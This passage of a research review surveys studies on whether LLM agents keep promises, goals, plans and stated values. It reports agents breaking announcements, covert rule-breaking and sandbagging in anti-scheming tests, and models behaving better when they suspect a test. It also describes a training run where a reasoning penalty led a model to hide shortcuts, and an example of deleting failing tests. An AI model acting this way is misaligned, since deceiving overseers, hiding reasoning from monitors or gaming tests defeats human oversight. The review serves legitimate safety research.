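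Anyone checking the messages only for threats would have missed the change, but the reviews were not generally misleading. Only 21% of them clearly praised or criticized a trader whose capital also changed. Of these, 129 of 195 favorable reviews came with more capital, and 24 of 29 critical ones came with less. The researchers therefore describe the problem as understatement, not deception. The rise in the gap is uncertain because most of it came from one of the five pressure levels. Without that level, the rise shrinks to 0.18 units and could be due to chance.

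### Reputation

For reputation to keep agents to their word, each agent needs a lasting identity, and its partners need a record of its actions and a reason to act on that record. A deployment can supply the identity and the record with identifiers and logs. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents use them well. Six models, instructed to maximize their own points, played four games in which each player has an incentive to exploit the others. On the scale below, 0% is the payoff when every player tries to exploit the others, and 100% is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

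| Arrangement | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| New partners each round, with a record of their past actions | 32% |
| The same, with records of their past partners too | 23% |
| The same partner every round | 59% |
| A mediator that chooses for players who delegate to it | 70% |
| Payments that players agree on beforehand | 80% |

The records helped only a little. Agents even cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record yet. The games measured cooperation rather than promise-keeping, and a record of how often each agent had kept its promises might have worked better. But the agents in the 10-round dinner games had something close to such a record, and GPT-5.2 still broke at least 90% of its announcements in every round. A bad reputation did it little harm there because the other agents could not exclude it.

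An agent's identity is also easier to change outside a game. A company can replace the model behind an agent's name, or give an agent with a bad record a new name. A record kept on the company as well as the agent would be harder to escape.

### Sanctions

A penalty can only work if the agent has something to lose. In a game this is usually points, which affect the agent's choices only because it is prompted to collect them. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports a game in which four participants could contribute to a shared pot and then pay to punish one another. The option to punish raised people's contributions in the final round by about 12 tokens, but models of every size contributed 0.25 to 2.32 tokens less when they had it. Punishing others also lowers the punisher's own payoff, as *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) points out, so each agent does best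 by leaving it to the others.

*Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) tested sanctions for offenses such as theft and arson in a simulated town of Grok agents. Sanctioned agents typically offended again within about one simulated hour. In one of the paper's studies, a single agent whose prompt encouraged it to offend received 54 of the 57 sanctions. The result shows that penalties failed to stop that agent, but it is weaker evidence about agents in general.

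The agreed payments in the *CoopEval* games probably worked better because they applied automatically and changed which choice earned the most points. Similarly, a company running an agent could put down a deposit that it forfeits if the agent breaks a promise. This might not change the agent's behavior, but it would give the company a reason to correct or replace the agent.

### Guilt

Charness and Dufwenberg's account of promises includes a number for how much another person's disappointment bothers the promiser. Nobody has established that a language model has any such feeling, and keeping a log or imposing a penalty could not give it one.

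Researchers can still test whether agents behave as if they felt guilt about breaking promises. They could copy Vanberg's design by having an agent decide whether to keep a promise that either it or another agent made, and they could vary how much the recipient is relying on the promise. If agents kept their own promises more often than those of other agents, people could make use of that pattern, but it would not be evidence of guilt, since a model could have learned it from human text.

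### Enforcement in software

Software can enforce some promises even when the agent has none of these motives. If an agent promises a reminder, the surrounding program can block the message containing that promise until the agent has scheduled the reminder. The user then depends on the scheduler rather than on the agent's later behavior.

Hyland-Wood and colleagues compared this kind of enforcement with record-keeping alone. When every action went into a signed log that nothing acted on, the agents committed as many offenses as they did without signatures. When software checked each action against a rule before allowing it, the software blocked 341 attempted offenses in 18 runs and let none through. However, the researchers had helped to design the system they tested, and their agents had no means of attacking it. Such rules also work only for acts that software can recognize, so they can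 enforce a promise to pay on time but not a promise to be fair.

Enforcement also depends on who controls the software. In another study, the agents belonged to three organizations, one of which ran the central system for all three. When that organization cheated, the system let through 71 offenses by the organization's agents and upheld all 55 of its false accusations. When each organization checked a shared record for itself, the same attempts to cheat led to no offenses or false convictions in 10 runs. The agents did little to protect themselves from the rigged system. They kept sending it reports that it ignored, and none of them proposed removing the cheating organization's agents.

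## Having an agent state goals, principles and plans before it acts

Software can block specific forbidden actions, but it can't easily check every decision against a broad aim such as reducing a fund's carbon emissions. Developers therefore also write a goal into the agent's prompt, have the agent write a plan, or train it to recall a set of principles before it acts. Researchers have tested whether these statements keep an agent acting in line with its aim, although in many of the experiments someone other than the agent wrote the statement.

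### A stock trader under pressure

Goal drift is an agent's movement away from its assigned goal during a task. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) measured it in *Technical Report* by having agents manage the investments of a fictional firm. The system prompt assigned a goal, such as minimizing the emissions of the companies in the portfolio. Some stocks suited that goal, and the others suited a competing one, such as maximizing profit. Each step was one quarter, in which the agent received new prices and could trade.

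In one version, the agent also received messages that favored the competing goal, such as complaints from investors or news of a rival's success. These messages never directly told the agent to change its goal. The researchers then compared its purchases with those it made without any pressure:

drift = share of budget spent on goal-aligned stocks without pressure − share spent on them with pressure

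An agent that spends 80% of its budget on low-emission stocks without pressure and 60% under pressure has a drift score of 0.2. The researchers counted negative differences as zero before averaging, so random variation alone would produce a small positive score.

The study tested four models from 2024. When the prompt only described the goal, scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents assigned to minimize emissions, and from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents assigned to maximize profit. Drift nearly disappeared when a stronger prompt told the agent to treat its assigned goal as its only goal, spend its whole budget on it, and ignore the other objective. That prompt was both more forceful and more specific about what to do, so it is unclear which made the difference.

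The stronger prompt was not enough in another version, where the agent first pursued profit as a temporary step toward reducing emissions and then had to return to its main goal. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought too few low-emission stocks in 240 runs, even after 64 steps, though it kept slightly too many of its old stocks in the hardest runs. The other models also tended to do worse at selling old stocks than at choosing new ones.

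Arike and colleagues tested whether the goal lost influence because it was far back in the text. They replaced the first phase with one equally long message of repeated filler, and most models drifted much less than they had after pursuing profit. This suggests self-conditioning, in which an agent's earlier outputs shape its later ones. To test this, they replaced the agent's earlier outputs with random strings, and drift rose with the number of strings. However, an agent that copies random strings has stopped trading, which is different from adopting the wrong goal. The researchers call this result only suggestive.

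At the end of some runs, the researchers asked the agent to state its goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never named the competing goal, while GPT-4o mini named it in a large majority of runs. For these models, asking about the goal detected drift fairly well.

### Naming the right goal and still drifting

That check worked less well on newer models. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) used the same simulation to test models including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the assigned goal was profit, the newer models showed almost no drift during 30 steps of pressure.

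The researchers then gave these models the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted and had them continue it for 10 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash drifted further. The versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash that reason before acting usually identified the right goal but did not fully pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to that goal.

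In the goal-switching version, agents could name their goal and still drift from it. They had to return to maximizing profit after a period of minimizing emissions, and most of those that took over from GPT-4o mini recognized this. These agents spent new money on profitable stocks but kept the environmental stocks they had inherited.

Some of this drift may have come from a misunderstanding. When Menon and colleagues stated explicitly that the budget included stocks the agent already held, GPT-5-mini went from pursuing the goal imperfectly to pursuing it consistently. The clearer prompt made little difference to most of the other models, so ambiguity cannot explain all of their drift.

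The researchers also tested whether a model would abandon a goal it had pursued itself. After each model had maximized profit for 15 steps, they rewrote the system prompt to assign the opposite goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept maximizing profit, while the reasoning version of Claude and the GPT and Gemini models switched. Menon and colleagues had suspected that models might be especially influenced by their own outputs, but to test this they would have needed to present the same history as another model's work.

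Inherited drift was also less common in a second simulation, in which agents sorted patients in an emergency room queue. Most models returned to the assigned goal, perhaps because sorting a queue leaves less room for interpretation than managing a portfolio. All the models in both simulations date from 2025 or earlier.

### Plans in the prompt

The trading agents received their goals from the researchers. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote their own plans for web, software and simulated household tasks. The plan then stayed in the prompt, but nothing forced the agent to follow it. A program counted a plan as followed if the agent completed every step the program could check, in the stated order. The agent could also do other things between those steps.

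By this measure, agents followed between 12% and 68% of their plans, depending on the model and the set of tasks. They rarely followed long ones. On one set of web tasks, DeepSeek-V4 followed 39% of its plans with four or five steps and 10% of those with eight to ten. But an agent has more chances to miss a step in a longer plan. An agent with a constant 80% chance of completing each step would follow about 37% of the shorter plans and 13% of the longer ones, so these figures do not show that a plan loses influence as the task goes on.

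Oota and colleagues also built programs that made the agent work through its plan as intended. Compared with leaving the plan in the prompt, the best of these programs raised success from 48% to 92% on the household tasks and from 36% to 44% on the software tasks. The best program for household tasks had the agent write several plans, try each one and keep the most promising result, so that gain may come as much from having several attempts as from following any one plan.

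Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, offer better evidence that a plan in the prompt can help, though the agents did not write it. The researchers analyzed 21,120 attempts by coding agents to fix software faults. The standard plan was to find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the fault, change the code and check the result. Agents fixed fewer faults without this plan. Repeating it every five steps led them to follow it more closely and fix more faults.

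Agents did worse with a poor plan than with no plan. Even sensible additions, such as running the existing tests first, could reduce success when they did not fit the way the model had learned to work. Agents also tended to follow the standard plan more closely in successful attempts, but this is weaker evidence that following it helps, because a difficult bug can make an agent both depart from the plan and fail.

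Reminders on a fixed schedule may come too late or when the agent doesn't need them. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a separate agent trained to detect drift and correct it during the task. Drift is hard to spot because it can build up through actions that each look reasonable.

### Removing a stored plan

Arjmandi (2026), in *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes*, removed an agent's plan instead of adding reminders. The agent played games from ARC-AGI-3, a test in which players must work out the rules for themselves. Ordinary code turned the agent's proposals into a stored plan, and the part of the agent that chose its moves consulted this plan at each step. Arjmandi switched off the store and left the rest of the system unchanged.

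The measure was the share of steps on which the agent neither took the planned action nor acted on the planned target. In one game, this share was 0% with the store and 100% without it. Each condition had three runs, but one run without the store had no plan to compare the agent's actions with, so the 100% comes from two runs.

Arjmandi concludes that the agent abandoned a plan it would otherwise have followed, but with the store switched off, the agent never saw that plan. The software computed in the background what the full system would have planned and compared the agent's moves with that, so the agent could match the plan only by coincidence. The result confirms that the store carried the plan into the agent's actions, but it does not show an agent giving up a commitment it had made.

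The agent also completed no levels in any of the 52 runs, with or without the store, so the experiment cannot show that sticking to the plan helped or that departing from it did harm. The full system may simply have persisted with plans that did not work, and Liu and colleagues' results suggest that following a poor plan can be worse than having none.

### Stated values and chosen actions

A value, such as equality or security, is broader than a plan and leaves more room for interpretation. In *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) tested seven models on 56 values in 132 settings, each combining one of 12 countries with one of 11 topics, such as health or religion. For each value and setting, the models rated their agreement with the value and, in a separate task, chose between an action that expressed the value and one that went against it, for a total of 14,784 actions.

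The researchers compared ratings with choices using an F1 score, on which 1 is a perfect match. GPT-4o-mini had the highest average, 0.56, and GPT-3.5-turbo the lowest, 0.18. These scores overstate the mismatch, at least for GPT-4o-mini, whose ratings and choices conflicted in only 15% of cases. The researchers treated disagreement with a value as the positive result, and an F1 score gives no credit for matching negative results. GPT-4o-mini's score therefore leaves out the many cases in which it endorsed a value and chose the action that expressed it.

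In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) turned 3,000 requests for advice on Reddit into 15,000 questions, each with four possible actions that reflected different values. Ten models and 47 people answered questions from this set and completed a standard questionnaire about their values. The correlation between how important they rated a value and how often they chose actions that reflected it was 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people. Each correlation covers only ten values, so the difference between the two means little.

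The correlation can be weak even if models and people follow their values, because the questionnaire asks about values in general, while each question about a real situation involves several competing values. Someone who cares about tradition may still choose a safer option when investing.

Neither study showed the models their earlier ratings when they chose an action, so both measure how well a stated value predicts a choice, not whether stating it changes the choice. Huang and colleagues came closer to testing that effect by naming a value in the prompt. Four models then picked the matching action 88.7% of the time on average. They did slightly worse when told to act as a person who held that value. Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped the most, by an average of 3.9%. A value named in the prompt can guide a choice, at least when one of the options was written to express it.

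*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) tested whether models act more consistently with their values if they reason first, using 4,941 requests for advice. For each request, a model rated whether the advice should encourage or discourage each of ten values. It then gave advice, either immediately or after four steps of written reasoning, and other models judged which values the advice supported. The table shows how well the advice matched the ratings in a sample of 500 requests. A perfect match scores 1, and random answers would score about 0.3.

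| Model | Immediate advice | Advice after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.44 | 0.40 |

Reasoning slightly worsened the match in three of the four models. GPT-4o often mentioned values such as achievement and power in its reasoning but left them out of its advice. The researchers call this "pseudo-deliberation." However, good advice often omits things the adviser has considered, and the scoring treated an omitted value as a neutral position. The models also did not see their earlier ratings while they reasoned, so the experiment did not test whether recalling a stated value helps.

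Rakshit and colleagues then had a system of several models compare each response with a target set of values and correct it. Rewriting the final advice improved the match more than correcting the reasoning did, as expected, since the score depended on the final advice.

### Training models to recall written principles

Training can make a principle influence a model even when the prompt doesn't include that principle. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems for deception, studied this approach in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, published in September 2025. They trained two OpenAI reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, to recall a written set of principles and reason about them before acting. One principle was not to deceive people or act covertly.

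The researchers tested the models in more than 180 situations that differed from the training tasks, looking for covert actions such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. The rate of these actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

Some of this reduction may have occurred because the models recognized that they were being tested, though it is unclear how much. Their written reasoning often mentioned this possibility, and the researchers found causal evidence that such awareness made covert actions less common. The rates in ordinary use, where a model has less reason to suspect a test, could therefore be higher than 0.3% or 0.4%.

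The result is stronger evidence for the whole training method than for recalling principles. Training changed the models' weights, which may have made covert actions less likely even when a model recalled no principles. Deleting the recalled principles from a trained model's reasoning just before it acts would help separate the two effects.

### When a penalty reaches the reasoning

Developers can also read a model's written reasoning to check whether it is cheating, but training can make that reasoning less informative. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe an example from Google, a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's reasoning as well. A shortcut means earning a high score without doing the task as intended, for example by writing code that passes its tests but doesn't work.

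Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that none of Google's released models came from. During training, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

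The 61% refers to how often the terms appeared, not to how many shortcuts the model mentioned. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and didn't mention 11 of them. If the 26% rise applies to the number of shortcuts, it took 126 at the end and didn't mention about 46 of them. The number it didn't mention would then have roughly quadrupled, while the number it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. The model was still mentioning most of its shortcuts, but apparently in fewer words.

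Google compared this run with a similar one in which the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in the second run, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the fall in the first.

An example shows why such a penalty can make what a model writes differ from what it does. Suppose a successful solution earns 1 point, an honest attempt succeeds 60% of the time, and a shortcut always succeeds. The table compares a half-point penalty for mentioning a shortcut with the same penalty for taking one.

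| What the model does | Average score if mentioning a shortcut costs 0.5 | Average score if taking a shortcut costs 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Makes an honest attempt | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Takes a shortcut and mentions it | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Takes a shortcut silently | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Training makes high-scoring behavior more common. If the penalty depends on what the model writes in its reasoning, shortcuts it doesn't mention there score best, so training favors them even if the model doesn't intend to hide anything. Penalizing the shortcut itself makes honest attempts score best, but some unmentioned shortcuts may still score well because the grader fails to detect them. Dragan and Popa give the accident as an example of why Google does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

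### Training for self-consistency

Another approach would reward a match between what a model states and what it does. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose this as part of a general method of training models for self-consistency. Ordinary training scores each response separately, so it can miss a contradiction between two responses that each look acceptable. Their method would also score related responses together:

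total score = ordinary training score + λ × average consistency score

In the simplest version, the consistency score is 0 when the responses fit together and −1 when they conflict. The number λ sets how much consistency counts. The ordinary score is still necessary because a model could be consistent by giving the same useless answer to every question.

Suppose a coding agent states that it would never delete a failing test, and then deletes one. The statement and the action together score −1. The agent could avoid this penalty by leaving failing tests alone or by admitting beforehand that it would delete them. Pres and colleagues discuss both training the behavior to fit the description and training the description to fit the behavior. With the second kind of training, developers could learn from the description that the agent deletes failing tests, but the agent would still delete them.

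Pres and colleagues review earlier methods that fit this framework, including some that train models to describe themselves accurately or to improve by using their own criticism. This earlier work does not establish that the approach would keep an agent to its goals over a long task. Pres and colleagues also cite an experiment in which consistency training made models more sycophantic.

The Google result also suggests that if the consistency score relied on the agent's own account of its actions, the agent could improve its score by leaving out the deletion. The scoring program would need to check the files themselves.
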